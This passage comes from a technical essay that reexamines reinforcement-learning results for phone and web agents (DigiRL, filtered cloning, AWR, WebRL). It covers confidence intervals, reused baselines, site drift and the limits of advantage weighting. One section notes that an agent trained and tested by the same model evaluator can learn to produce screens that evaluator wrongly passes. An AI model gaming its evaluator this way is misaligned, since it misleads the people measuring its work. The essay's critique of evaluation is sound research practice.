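The ± figures in the results table are standard deviations across repeated trainings, all tested on the same 96 instructions. Filtered cloning's ± 0.9 on shopping is what three agents would produce by completing 43, 44 and 45 tasks. DigiRL's ± 0.0 on the general training tasks means that both trained agents completed 61 of 96. Neither figure shows how the agents would do on another 96 tasks. Averaging several trainings reduces some of the noise in a score, but not the noise from the choice of tasks, which is the same for every training.

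If the scores of 57.8% and 67.2% had come from separate samples of 96 tasks, their variances would add, and the interval around the 9.4-point lead would extend 13.6 points either way, well past zero. A team would need about 410 tasks per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

Both agents attempted the same tasks, however, and this allows a sharper comparison. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first agent completed and c the number that only the second completed. The standard error of the gap is then

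√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose DigiRL led by nine tasks because it completed 12 that filtered cloning failed and failed 3 that filtered cloning completed. The interval would be 7.7 points either way, and the lead would be clear. If those counts were 25 and 16, the lead would be the same, but the interval would grow to 12.9 points and the result would be inconclusive. The results table contains only totals, so readers cannot tell which case applies. Anyone who tests agents this way should save the outcome of every task and publish how many tasks each agent completed that the other failed.

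Pooling the four groups of tasks also helps. With live runs, DigiRL's average lead is 11.1 points, with an interval of about 7 points either way even without the paired calculation. The lead is therefore probably real, although each method was trained with live runs only twice, so luck in training could explain part of it. Offline, the average lead is 0.5 points with an equally wide interval, so the data are compatible with a modest benefit, a modest loss, or no difference.

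### Who judged the runs

The same evaluator, Gemini 1.5 Pro, provided both the training reward and the test score. An agent trained this way can learn to produce screens that the evaluator passes by mistake, and the test will count them as successes. Human judgments are the only check on this. Bai and colleagues collected them for each method's best training run, as scored by the evaluator.

| Test tasks and method | Human judges | Evaluator |
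|---|---|---|
| General, offline: filtered cloning | 55.2% | 53.1% |
| General, offline: DigiRL | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| General, live: filtered cloning | 59.4% | 61.5% |
| General, live: DigiRL | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| Shopping, offline: filtered cloning | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| Shopping, offline: DigiRL | 57.3% | 55.2% |
| Shopping, live: filtered cloning | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| Shopping, live: DigiRL | 68.8% | 71.9% |

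When human judges scored the results, DigiRL's one clear offline lead, on the general tasks, shrank from 10.4 points to 1.1. The judges confirmed its live leads, which they put at 10.6 points on the general tasks and 7.3 on shopping.

DigiRL's apparent 11.5-point lead in the offline shopping rows, as scored by human judges, comes from showing only the best of three training runs. The three runs averaged 45.8% and the best scored 55.2%, so the other two must have averaged about 41%, below all but the weakest result one would expect from filtered cloning. A team could train and test several agents and keep the best, but a team that trains only once would more likely get a result like the other two.

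The evaluator also checked the screen after every step and ended the run at the first one it judged successful. Repeated checks make a false pass more likely. If the evaluator wrongly passed 1% of screens and its errors were independent, a failing 20-step run would have an 18% chance of being marked a success. Successive screens look alike, so the real figure would be lower. The agent also didn't have to recognize when it was done, as it must in everyday use.

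Xiong and colleagues later tested DigiRL's original evaluation prompt on phone runs from AndroidWorld, where programs check the true outcome. The prompt's verdicts were right 77.3% of the time on average across six judge models. The tasks and judge models differed from DigiRL's, so this figure is weak evidence about DigiRL's own scores, but the prompt needs to be checked again before anyone uses it on other tasks.

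### A narrow set of tasks

The hardest shopping tasks combine only three operations. A typical one is to go to costco.com, search for "bose soundsport free" and select the first entry. Test tasks differ from training tasks mainly in the combination of shop and product, so it makes sense that filtered cloning scored about the same on both (44.7% and 45.8%).

The general tasks are also simpler than they sound. In the examples that guide the evaluator, a request for a good restaurant in Portland counts as complete when a Google search page shows a map preview with some restaurants. For many of these tasks, typing the request into the search bar and pressing Enter is enough. An agent can therefore learn one routine and use it on most of the set, which helps explain the steep rise from 14.6%.

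The two sets left out logins and shopping carts and never required the agent to carry information from one app to another. Runs lasted at most 20 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about long tasks, where judging individual steps should matter most.

### The 2025 rerun and the changing sites

Some of the same researchers trained and tested the methods again in *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), as baselines for a new method that learns a Q-function from recorded runs. They collected new recordings with AutoUI, used the same evaluator, and again tested on the first 96 instructions.

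| Agent | General test tasks, 2024 | General test tasks, 2025 | Shopping test tasks, 2024 | Shopping test tasks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoUI | 14.6% | 22.9% | 17.7% | 25.0% |
| Filtered cloning, offline | 50.7% | 54.5% | 45.8% | 43.8% |
| DigiRL, offline | 62.8% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 47.6% |
| DigiRL, with live runs | 71.9% | 74.5% | 67.2% | 57.3% |

DigiRL's offline lead over filtered cloning fell from 12.1 points to 4.5 on general test tasks and rose from zero to 3.8 on shopping test tasks. On the training tasks, where DigiRL had lost both comparisons in 2024, it now led by 2.5 and 5.9 points. DigiRL led in all four comparisons, by about 4 points on average, which is the best evidence so far that its offline phase adds something to filtered cloning on phones. The effect is small, and confirming a 3.8-point lead on separate samples of tasks would take about 2,700 tasks per agent.

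The supervised baseline's score also changed. With no additional training, AutoUI completed 24 shopping tasks (25.0%) instead of 17 (17.7%). This difference is within the sampling error, but it affects the calculated gains. Measured from 25.0%, filtered cloning gained 18.8 points on shopping, about a third less than in 2024. That was 83% of DigiRL's total offline gain of 22.6 points. The rerun did not include filtered cloning with live runs, so nobody has repeated the comparison in which DigiRL did best.

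With live runs, DigiRL dropped by 10 points on shopping but gained slightly on the general tasks. Bai and colleagues traced the drop to two of the five shops. By 2025, Newegg often blocked the agent from its site, and Costco's site no longer accepted the Enter key. If the test tasks are spread evenly over the shops, a shop that blocks the agent completely lowers the highest possible score by 20 points.

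The 2024 experiments had already shown a milder form of this drift. A frozen DigiRL agent got worse at shopping tasks within days, while a second copy that Bai and colleagues kept training on fresh runs from the same days held its level. This is one pair of curves from noisy measurements, so it doesn't show how quickly agents get worse in general. It does support the advice to compare methods only when they were tested on the same days. Otherwise, a new method may score above or below last year's published result because a shop changed its login page.

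### Phone agents in 2026

DigiRL's comparison with prompted general models is out of date. In 2024, GPT-4V completed 8.3% of the shopping test tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 11.5%. General models are now far stronger, and most developers test on the 116 tasks of AndroidWorld. *Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) reported 66.4% on AndroidWorld for a seven-billion-parameter model and 73.3% for a system that coordinates several agents. *Coati* (November 2026), an installable phone agent, averaged 86.5% over three trials and solved 95 of the 116 tasks in all three.

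The strongest rival in the same test averaged 77.6%. With only 116 tasks, the simple confidence interval around that 8.9-point lead is nearly 10 points either way, so sampling error could still explain the lead. Repeated trials on the same tasks do make the comparison more reliable than this interval suggests. The MobileWorld benchmark has longer tasks that span several apps. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives 82.1% for a 27-billion-parameter model on the tasks that use only the screen, and 85.5% when the model could take 100 steps instead of 50.

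Agents can score much lower on real phones than in an emulator. The agent in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld tasks but only 42.0% of a separate set of tasks, mostly in Chinese apps, on physical phones. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so the switch from emulator to phone is not the only cause of the gap.

Recovery from mistakes is another weak point. In DigiRL's failure analysis, training on the agent's runs reduced failures to recover more consistently than any other kind of failure. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang et al., 2026) measured recovery directly by restoring AndroidWorld runs to the moment just after an agent's first mistake and letting another agent continue. On 80 human-checked cases, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a model specialized for operating screens, completed 40.0% from that point, compared with 56.3% when it started the same tasks from the beginning. Recovery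 also depended heavily on the software around the model. Gemini Flash 3.0 recovered in 27.5% of the cases alone and in 67.5% inside an agent framework called MobileRun.

Offline reinforcement learning is still useful here. Lim and colleagues released a training set of 8,499 decision points from recorded runs. About half come from just before or just after the first mistake in a failed run, and the rest come from earlier in failed runs or from successful runs. Training on this set improved both recovery from mistakes and success from a clean start.

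## What the website experiments show

On phones, DigiRL's offline phase beat filtered cloning by a few points at most. The main website comparison, *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also tests plain AWR. It trained two open models with several methods and tested them on WebArena-Lite, whose 165 human-checked tasks cover a forum, a code-hosting site, a map service, a shop and the shop's administration pages (CMS).

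### The comparison on 165 tasks

The two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, read each page as simplified HTML. Both began with supervised training on about 1,100 human demonstrations, and each of the other methods continued from the resulting agent. WebRL, the team's own method, trains the agent online on new tasks that GPT-4o writes from the agent's failures, and it uses a different loss from AWR. The table gives success rates, with the number of completed tasks in parentheses.

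| Method | Training after the demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | 4.8% (8) | 6.1% (10) |
| Supervised | None | 20.6% (34) | 22.4% (37) |
| Filtered cloning | Recorded runs | 23.0% (38) | 24.8% (41) |
| AWR | The same recorded runs | 28.5% (47) | 27.9% (46) |
| DigiRL | Live runs on a fixed set of tasks | 30.3% (50) | 31.5% (52) |
| WebRL | Live runs on new tasks in each phase | 42.4% (70) | 43.0% (71) |

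WebRL's Llama agent completed 62 more tasks than the untrained model. Imitating the human demonstrations accounts for 26 of these, and filtered cloning for another four. AWR completed nine more tasks than filtered cloning, DigiRL three more than AWR, and WebRL 20 more than DigiRL. With GLM-4, AWR completed only five more tasks than filtered cloning. Advantage weighting therefore accounts for at most about a seventh of the total gain with Llama and a twelfth with GLM-4.

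With Llama, four of the nine tasks in AWR's lead over filtered cloning come from the shop, where filtered cloning did worse than the supervised agent it started from. The supervised agent and AWR each completed 8 of the 45 shop tasks, while filtered cloning completed 4. On the forum and the code-hosting site, both methods improved on the supervised agent, and AWR finished one and two tasks ahead of filtered cloning, respectively.

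### How much data each method had

The methods in the table trained on different amounts of data. Qi and colleagues trained filtered cloning and AWR on the runs from WebRL's first phase, in which the supervised agent attempted 500 newly written tasks. If it tried each task once, both methods learned from about 500 recorded runs. DigiRL interacted with the sites for eight rounds on the first-phase tasks, and WebRL went through eight phases with 500 new tasks in each. If every DigiRL round covered all 500 tasks, DigiRL and WebRL each collected about 4,000 runs, eight times as many as AWR.

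Filtered cloning and AWR are therefore the only methods that can be compared on the same recordings, but they did not get the same amount of training. The filter kept runs above the 70th percentile, roughly the best 150 of 500, while AWR used all of them. Both methods made a single pass through their data in batches of 128. At ten steps per run, about the length of the reference solutions, that comes to about 39 updates for AWR and 12 for filtered cloning. Both used a learning rate ten times lower than in the supervised stage. Some of AWR's lead may come from the extra updates. The published settings also omit AWR's temperature, so readers can't tell how strongly it favored the better actions.

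The labels were also noisy. They came from a trained reward model, whose labels matched human labels on 79.4% of 100 runs. If the model has the same error rate on successes and failures, and the agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts, about half of the runs labeled as successes are actually failures. Both methods would learn from these mislabeled runs, though AWR's value network averages the labels of many similar runs, which may reduce the effect.

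DigiRL's small lead over AWR is surprising, given that it probably had eight times as much data and collected it live. Qi and colleagues attribute this to DigiRL's fixed set of tasks, some of which were too hard for the agent to earn any reward. When they gave DigiRL new tasks in each phase, its success rate rose considerably, though it stayed below WebRL's. When they restricted WebRL to the first-phase tasks, it did only slightly better than DigiRL. Most of WebRL's 20-task lead therefore depends on getting new tasks.

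Another experiment stops WebRL after its first phase, when its data are most similar to AWR's. Qi and colleagues varied which old successful runs the agent trained on again, sorting them by the probability the current agent assigned to the recorded actions. The agent completed 52 tasks with moderately probable actions, 46 with only highly probable ones, and 38 with only improbable ones. AWR completed 47 using the same first-phase runs without the old ones. WebRL was therefore about five tasks ahead of AWR after one phase, and the other 18 tasks of its final lead came from seven more phases of live practice. The choice of old runs alone changed the score by up to 14 tasks, more than the gap between AWR and filtered cloning.

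### Testing the nine-task and three-task leads

With Llama, AWR completes nine more of the 165 tasks than filtered cloning, a lead of 5.5 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of 165 tasks, the 95% interval would extend 9.4 points either way and so include zero. Under the paired calculation used for the phone results, the interval would exclude zero if the agents' results differed on at most 21 tasks, for example with AWR alone completing 15 and filtered cloning alone completing six. If they differed on 23 (16 against seven), it would include zero. Qi and colleagues publish only success rates, so we can't tell whether the paired interval includes zero.

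DigiRL's three-task lead over AWR could not pass this test, because the interval would include zero even if DigiRL completed every task that AWR did and three more. WebRL's 20-task lead over DigiRL is 12.1 percentage points, plus or minus 10.3, so it passes even without pairing.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues ran each agent three times on WebArena-Lite and applied a paired test to the average result on each task. A gap of 5.6 points gave a p-value of 0.017, so two equally good agents would rarely differ by that much. A gap of 3.7 points gave 0.15, which is weak evidence of a difference. AWR's lead is 5.5 points with Llama and 3.0 with GLM-4. By that standard, the first is near the limit of what three runs per task can detect and the second is below it.

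Neither test covers the variation between training runs. Qi and colleagues trained WebRL with three different prompts for writing new tasks, and the agents completed 70, 67 and 72 tasks, so a small change to the training procedure can move the score by five tasks. They also trained WebRL with four random seeds, and each time it outperformed all the baselines after the last phase.

AWR beat filtered cloning with both models, which makes a real advantage more likely. Its lead averaged 4.2 points across the two models, about the same as DigiRL's average offline lead in the 2025 phone rerun. Weighting recorded actions seems to help a little, but 165 tasks are too few to measure the gain well.

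### Long tasks and repeated clicks

Qi and colleagues also sorted the failures into four types: getting stuck midway, failing to recover from a mistake, stopping on the wrong page, and never making a reasonable attempt. The supervised agent and the one trained with filtered cloning often got stuck, repeating an action that no longer had any effect. On the shop's administration pages, for example, the supervised agent kept scrolling down when it had to analyze a table. WebRL got stuck much less often, and it had the lowest rates of stopping on the wrong page and of never making a reasonable attempt. It also learned to revise a search. When "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" found nothing useful, it searched for "Pharmacy near CMU" instead.

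Methods that copy single steps are probably prone to loops. Scrolling is common in successful runs, so cloning makes it more probable everywhere, even on pages the agent has already scrolled to the end. A value network can in principle penalize repeated scrolling once it stops raising the chance of success. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from value estimates, because WebRL also trained through live interaction, where the agent encountered its own loops.

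The supervised and filtered-cloning agents' success rates also fell noticeably as tasks became longer. DigiRL did better on medium-length tasks but struggled with those needing more than ten steps, and WebRL held up best. Qi and colleagues explain that a correct early step earns nothing if the agent fails later, so long tasks give few useful signals.

This measure of length favors the strongest agent, though. The analysis excluded tasks that no agent completed and defined the length of each remaining task as the number of steps in the shortest successful run. If only WebRL solved a long task, that task adds a success for WebRL and a failure for every other agent. The long group is probably small too, because the agents left many of the 165 tasks unsolved. The direction of the result is plausible, but the size of the gap on long tasks is less reliable than the overall scores.

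### Cloning fresh successes

In November 2026, Feng and colleagues published a result that seems to contradict WebRL's comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B, AWR scored 29.5% and DigiRL 31.0%, while plain repeated sampling, which is filtered cloning on the agent's own fresh runs, scored 40.9%.

Feng and colleagues took the AWR and DigiRL scores from Qi and colleagues' paper rather than measuring them again, and left out the map tasks, which their agents could not reach. Converting the original percentages for the other four sites into task counts gives the same totals that Feng and colleagues report.

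| Site (tasks) | AWR | DigiRL |
|---|---|---|
| Forum (19) | 11 | 11 |
| Code hosting (30) | 8 | 8 |
| Shop (45) | 8 | 8 |
| CMS (35) | 11 | 13 |
| Total (129) | 38 = 29.5% | 40 = 31.0% |

AWR's score rose from 28.5% to 29.5% only because the test set changed. DigiRL's lead shrank from three tasks to two.

Feng and colleagues did run repeated sampling themselves, but their Llama agent started from what they call the WebRL checkpoint, which is stronger than an ordinary instruction-tuned model. If this was the finished WebRL agent, which scores 45.8% on these tasks, repeated sampling made it worse. If it was WebRL's supervised agent, the comparison with AWR is fairer. The paper's wording fits either reading, so the 40.9% result is weak evidence about how well repeated sampling works.

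The runs with Qwen2.5-3B are easier to interpret because that model started from ordinary behavior cloning. Repeated sampling raised its success rate from 20.2% to 36.5%, a gain of about 21 of the 129 tasks. This gain is well outside the sampling error and more than twice AWR's lead over filtered cloning in Qi and colleagues' table. The cloning score matches, on each of the four sites, the one Wei and colleagues published for the same model, so it is probably reused as well, but both teams cloned the same demonstrations.

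Several things besides the missing weights could explain why repeated sampling beat AWR:

- **More data.** The agent probably made six attempts at each of 551 tasks, or about 3,300 runs, compared with about 500 for AWR.
- **Better labels.** Feng and colleagues judged success mainly with rules written for each task. AWR's labels came from the reward model that was right about 80% of the time.
- **More training.** Their agent made three passes through the data in batches of 32. AWR made one pass in batches of 128.
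- **A different test setup.** The two teams ran the sites separately and about two years apart.

The Qwen result shows that a simple method can gain a lot from new successful runs, and that this gain can easily exceed what AWR has shown on recordings. It doesn't show that equal weights are better than advantage weights. When both methods trained on the same recorded runs, AWR led filtered cloning with both of Qi and colleagues' models. A team could settle the question by training AWR on the 3,300 fresh runs, failures included, from the same starting model.

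Its size varies from test to test. The next table adds SCOPE, Feng and colleagues' method, which saves the parts of earlier attempts that worked and replays them so that the next attempt can continue from there.

| Test | Model | Supervised | Repeated sampling | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite without maps | Qwen2.5-3B | 20.2% | 36.5% | 40.2% |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | Qwen2.5-3B | 24.1% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
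| WebVoyager (live sites) | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 37.3% | 42.8% |
| WebShop (simulated shop) | Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6% | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| WebShop (simulated shop) | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.6% | 68.0% | 85.2% |

On live sites, repeated sampling added only 2.0 and 3.9 points, perhaps because the agents found fewer successes there or because the sites changed.

SCOPE also trains by plain cloning of successful runs. Its advantage comes from finding better runs to copy, and on WebArena-Lite it used about as many model calls as repeated sampling. With the Llama agent, it reached 54.3%, again starting from the WebRL checkpoint. During training, a helper model received information from each task's answer check, such as the address of the target page. Without this information, the score of one SCOPE variant fell only from 53.6% to 52.7%.

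Bai and colleagues trained their WebGym agent only on its own successful live runs, a method they call equivalent to online filtered cloning. Its success rate on WebGym's own test tasks rose from 26.2% to 42.9% without using a value network or weighting the training examples.

### When papers reuse each other's baselines

Like Feng and colleagues, Wei and colleagues reuse these scores. Their figures for filtered cloning, AWR, DigiRL and WebRL match those of Qi and colleagues. For each baseline they report the higher of their own reproduction and the published result, so the identical figures are not a second measurement. The AWR scores of 28.5% in two papers and 29.5% in a third all come from one training run.

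Reused scores are a problem here, as in the phone tests, because the test changes. On websites, the changes come from expired logins, altered databases and model judges. *Guides That Cause Actions* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores up to 20 points apart for the same commercial agent on two installations of one benchmark. A difference that large could explain the entire 11.4-point gap between AWR and repeated sampling in Feng and colleagues' Llama results.

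The number of steps allowed also matters. Feng and colleagues allowed 30 steps on WebArena-Lite, and Pham-Dinh and colleagues allowed 40. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 with limits of 15 and 25 actions. The researchers reset the websites and recreated the logins before each evaluation, and people reviewed the evaluator's verdicts afterwards.

Rerunning the baselines takes more work but gives a fairer comparison. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces DigiRL on WebArena-Lite with six rounds of live interaction. It also starts DigiRL, WebRL and its own method from the same supervised checkpoints, which removes the confound in Feng and colleagues' Llama results.

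The label "offline reinforcement learning" can also be misleading. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares its agent, which practices mostly on simulated pages, with a baseline given that label. On WebArena, DynaWeb scored 31.0%, the baseline 26.7%, and two agents with supervised training 15.8% and 22.3%. The baseline agent, trained with the WebRL framework, first explored websites live. A reward model scored its runs, and the policy then learned from the stored runs. It therefore had much fresher data than a team with an old archive, and it did not use AWR's loss. The supervised agents also learned from different data, so the gap between their scores and the baseline's doesn't measure the benefit of offline reinforcement learning.

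Ding and colleagues describe a test on all 812 WebArena tasks, but their per-site scores for GPT-4o and the untrained Llama model exactly match those Qi and colleagues measured on WebArena-Lite. Their table therefore seems to mix two test sets. Its averages also weight each site equally, regardless of how many tasks it has.

### Where general models stand

When Qi and colleagues published their WebRL results, their trained eight-billion-parameter model was far ahead of the commercial models they tested with a simple prompt. GPT-4-Turbo completed 17.6% of the WebArena-Lite tasks and GPT-4o completed 13.9%. By 2025 the lead over commercial models had nearly disappeared. Wei and colleagues measured 39.4% (65 tasks) for OpenAI's o3, compared with 70 tasks for WebRL. Wei and colleagues' own agent, trained online after the same kind of supervised training, completed 44.8% (74 tasks).

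General models have since moved well ahead. In October 2026, Steel.dev's leaderboard for the full WebArena benchmark listed a top score of 74.3%, from a February system built on the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. The second-place system combines Gemini 3 Pro with a separately trained vision model of 72 billion parameters. These scores cover all 812 tasks and come from systems with elaborate software around the model, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for WebArena-Lite. *GPT-6 Astra* presents OpenAI's newer model as the best yet at using computers and browsers. A small trained agent can still be useful where a team needs to run its own model, but beating a prompted general model from 2024 is no longer evidence that a training method works well.

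### Why matching recorded clicks is different from finishing tasks

Scoring an agent on recorded pages avoids the slowness and noise of live tests. The agent sees each page from a recorded run and chooses the next action, and its score is the share of choices that match the recording. Gan and colleagues built WebMRE, published in September 2026, for this kind of test. It contains 5,293 steps from successful runs on 541 WebArena tasks. An answer is correct if its format is valid and the action type, chosen element and any typed text all match the recording. The same model always gets the same score, and a full test takes less than an hour on one GPU.

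The ranking on this test is the reverse of what the live results would suggest. The best fine-tuned model, with four billion parameters, matched 43.2% of the recorded steps. Without fine-tuning, Claude Opus 4.8 matched 26.1%, GPT-5.5 25.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 20.4%. Gan and colleagues say this is expected because the small model was trained on data from the same source, and don't claim that it is more capable.

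A recorded action is only one way to do a step. In one example, the recorded agent scrolled down toward a product's reviews, while the model clicked the link "12 Reviews". The test counts this as an error, although the link probably leads to the same place. Fine-tuning teaches a model the habits of whoever made the recordings, which raises its score on such steps even if it completes no more tasks.

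The model also never has to recover from a mistake in this test, because after a wrong click the next question still shows the page that the recorded run reached. On six-step tasks, an agent that always copies the first five steps and then gives the wrong final answer matches 83% of the steps but completes no tasks, while an agent that matches only half of the steps but chooses workable alternatives for the rest completes all of them. Averaging over steps also gives long runs more influence than short ones. The median WebMRE task has six steps and the longest has 71.

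Recorded pages can be inaccurate too. Gan and colleagues made the screenshots by opening each step's address again, which doesn't restore changes made within a page, so they marked 59% of the steps as possibly out of date. A nine-billion-parameter model trained to output only actions matched the recorded action in 37.2% of those steps and 47.2% of the others. Some recorded targets were also wrong. When three models reviewed 465 suspicious steps, they moved 225 of the labels to a different element.

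Step accuracy is still useful for quick comparisons between versions of one model trained on the same recordings. If a new version scores much lower, something has probably gone wrong. Only a live test can show whether a gain of one or two points means the agent completes more tasks.

Gan and colleagues also tried to improve a model by optimizing its offline score directly. They started with a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter model that matched the recorded action on 43.6% of test steps. For each of 1,500 training steps, the model produced eight answers, and GRPO rewarded those that matched the recorded action. In one version, part of the reward also depended on whether a short instruction the model wrote before its action led it to the right action. After two rounds, the average training reward had risen from about 0.45 to more than 0.80, but test accuracy was 43.3% with the additional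 reward and 42.9% without it, both slightly below the starting point.

There were only two rounds, and the starting model was already strong. But the reward also gave the model little information beyond what it had seen in fine-tuning. All the recorded runs were successes, and the reward only measured agreement with them, so it could not show that a different action would have worked better or that a recorded one was unnecessary.

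## Why reweighting recorded actions has limits

On both phones and websites, advantage weighting beat filtered cloning by only a few points when both methods trained on the same recordings. Noisy tests explain part of the small gap, but the method also has limits of its own. A team can check the recordings for most of these limits before training.

### Actions that nobody recorded

AWR's ideal policy multiplies each action's recorded probability by exp(A/β), up to a common scaling, so an action that was never recorded keeps a probability of zero. Suppose the results page in the mouse example also has a price filter. None of the ten runs used it, although an agent that sets it would find the right mouse in 90% of attempts. Lowering β moves the policy toward always sorting, which succeeds 67% of the time, and no value of β does better. *ALOE* (2026), which trains robot policies with similar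 weights, also notes that the update raises the likelihood only of actions in the stored data.

Reweighting can do slightly more for an action that was recorded once than for one that was never recorded. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 70 click the first result, 29 sort by price and one sets the filter. Given the correct value of every action, filtered cloning raises the probability of setting the filter from 1% to 3%. It cannot raise it much further, because it multiplies the probability by Q/V and Q is never above 1. AWR also reaches 3% at β = 0.5, but it reaches 26% at β = 0.1. However, the recordings contain only one outcome for the filter. If that run failed because of a later mistake, setting the filter will look worse than an average action.

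Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, explains why filtered cloning is so cautious about rare actions. He proves that it solves a constrained problem like the one behind AWR, but with a different measure of change, the χ² divergence:

χ²(π‖μ) = Σ μ(a|s) · (π(a|s) / μ(a|s) − 1)², summed over the actions a.

Raising an action from 1% to 26% adds 6.25 to this sum but only 0.85 to the KL divergence that AWR uses. The recorded actions also determine the allowed amount of change on each screen, so it is not a setting. It equals the variance of their Qs divided by the square of their mean, which is also the relative improvement from the first better choice. For the ten mouse runs it is 0.64, which raises the success rate from 0.30 to 0.49, matching the tally.

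However, pretraining data includes price filters on other sites, so a language model gives this one some probability before fine-tuning. If successful runs in another recorded shop used a filter, copying them may make the filter more likely here too. The calculation therefore describes the target of training, and a network that generalizes well can learn a better policy than that target. Training on this page still pushes the filter's probability down, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and only recorded actions gain.

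Developers can estimate how often the recordings contain the best action by picking about 50 recorded screens at random, asking a person or a stronger model for the best next action on each, and counting how often any recorded run took it. Where the best action is missing, changing the weighting temperature won't help. More varied recordings can help, and so can a Q-function that scores actions sampled from the agent, though it may overrate actions that the recordings provide no evidence about. Sampling is also unlikely to find actions the agent rarely takes. If the agent would set the filter 5% of the time, 16 samples have a 56% chance of including that action, but if it would do so 1% of the time, the chance is only 15%.

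### One recorded action per screen

On the mouse page, the weights can shift probability from clicking to sorting because the records contain both actions for the same page. Real pages rarely repeat exactly. Suppose each of the ten runs showed a different advertisement, so the records contain ten distinct screens with one action each. The loss on each screen is −w · log π(a|s), which is lowest when the policy takes the recorded action with probability 1, whether the weight w is 0.2 or 20.

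Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) prove in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* that if each state in the data appears with only one action and the actions are discrete, AWR's update leads to a policy that clones the data. They call the first condition "state-determines-action". Two nearly identical screens with different actions still satisfy it, because only exactly equal states count as the same. Deep networks can also tell such similar inputs apart.

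The researchers tested the prediction with BitFlip, a game whose state is a row of N bits and a step counter. Each action flips one bit. Flipping a 0 to a 1 earns +1 and flipping a 1 to a 0 earns -1, so the best score over five steps is 5. With large N, the agent almost never sees the same state twice. AWR began to deteriorate at N = 8, which gives 1,280 states, and at N = 20 to 30 its agent struggled to flip even one zero bit. Their method, QWR, still did well at N = 30, with about five billion states. QWR learns a Q-function and uses it to score several actions for each stored state, instead of depending on the one recorded action.

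BitFlip is an easy case for a Q-function because the reward immediately follows each flip. An agent in an online shop learns only at the end of a run whether it succeeded, so a Q-function trained on such runs will be less accurate. BitFlip is also a hard case for AWR, because the network is trained from scratch. A pretrained model treats two versions of a results page as similar, so when their recorded actions conflict, it favors the action with the larger weight. This effect depends on the model fitting the data imperfectly. Fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data, and further passes can gradually remove the effect of the weights. Saving the model after each pass and testing each saved model live would show whether this happens.

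The value network can cause the same collapse. If every screen is unique, a large enough network can memorize the outcome of each run, so that V is 1 on every screen of a successful run and 0 on every screen of a failed one. Every advantage is then 0 under both the final-outcome and one-step estimates, so every weight is 1 and the method reduces to plain cloning, as when Shin and colleagues set all the rewards to zero. Holding out a tenth of the runs reveals the problem, because the network's error will be far higher on those than on the runs it trained on. An easy remedy is to split the runs in half, train a value network on each half, and use each network to score the other half.

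Merging equivalent pages, as Chen and colleagues did with their trees of web runs, addresses the cause. After merging, it is useful to count the screens with at least two different recorded actions, because the weights can move probability directly from one recorded action to another only on those screens.

### One outcome per recorded action

Unique screens also leave only one outcome for each action. If the advantage is the final outcome minus V, a step from a successful run gets the weight exp((1 − V)/β) and a step from a failed run gets exp(−V/β). At equal V, the first is larger by a factor of

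exp(1/β).

Suppose 18% of the recorded steps come from successful runs and V is the same on every screen.

| β | Weight of a success relative to a failure | Share of total weight on failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.02% |

At β = 0.2 and below, the policy learns almost entirely from successes, as in filtered cloning. The main difference is that successes on hard screens get more weight than successes on easy ones. At β = 0.2, a success from a screen with V = 0.2 counts 20 times as much as one from a screen with V = 0.8. This can help with hard tasks, much as DigiRL's task-level filter does, but it also gives more weight to lucky successes.

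A run can succeed by luck, for instance because the shop happened to list the cheapest mouse first that day. V is usually low on such a page, so the lucky click gets a large weight. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives an example with three actions, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the other two are gambles. Among the runs that received exactly 1, a third had gambled. A model that learns which actions preceded a reward of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, even with unlimited data.

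When outcomes are 0 or 1, an action's average weight is proportional to 1 − Q + Q · exp(1/β). This rises with Q, so over enough runs luck weakens the preference for the better action but doesn't reverse it. With partial credit, luck can reverse it. Suppose one action always earns 0.6, and another earns 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The first is better on average, 0.6 against 0.5, but at β = 0.1 the second's average weight is about 27 times as large. A team whose evaluator awards partial scores should therefore estimate advantages with a value network that averages over runs, or convert the scores to pass or fail.

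For outcomes of 0 and 1, Russo proves that a policy that exactly imitates the successful runs never succeeds less often than the policy that produced them. When the method fails, it does so by barely changing the policy. In his example, one of two actions succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the behavior policy picks each equally often. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to always choosing the better action. AWR could close the rest with accurate advantages and a very low temperature, but telling the two actions apart reliably would take about 39,000 attempts at each.

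His result also provides a test that needs no new runs. On the screens of the successful runs, the χ² divergence between the new policy and the old one equals the expected relative improvement, to a first approximation. If the two policies give actions nearly the same probabilities, a live test will probably show no gain. A large divergence is harder to interpret when there are few successes, because a network that has only memorized them also diverges a lot from the old policy. The new policy cannot reproduce the conditions in which those runs succeeded. For example, it can copy the clicks of an agent that found an item in stock, but the item may be gone.

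### A few steps carry most of the weight

Lowering the temperature makes AWR more selective, and it also reduces the amount of data that the policy effectively learns from. Take 1,000 recorded steps, of which 900 have an advantage of 0, 90 have 0.2 and 10 have 0.7. (Real data would also include negative advantages.) The effective sample size changes as follows:

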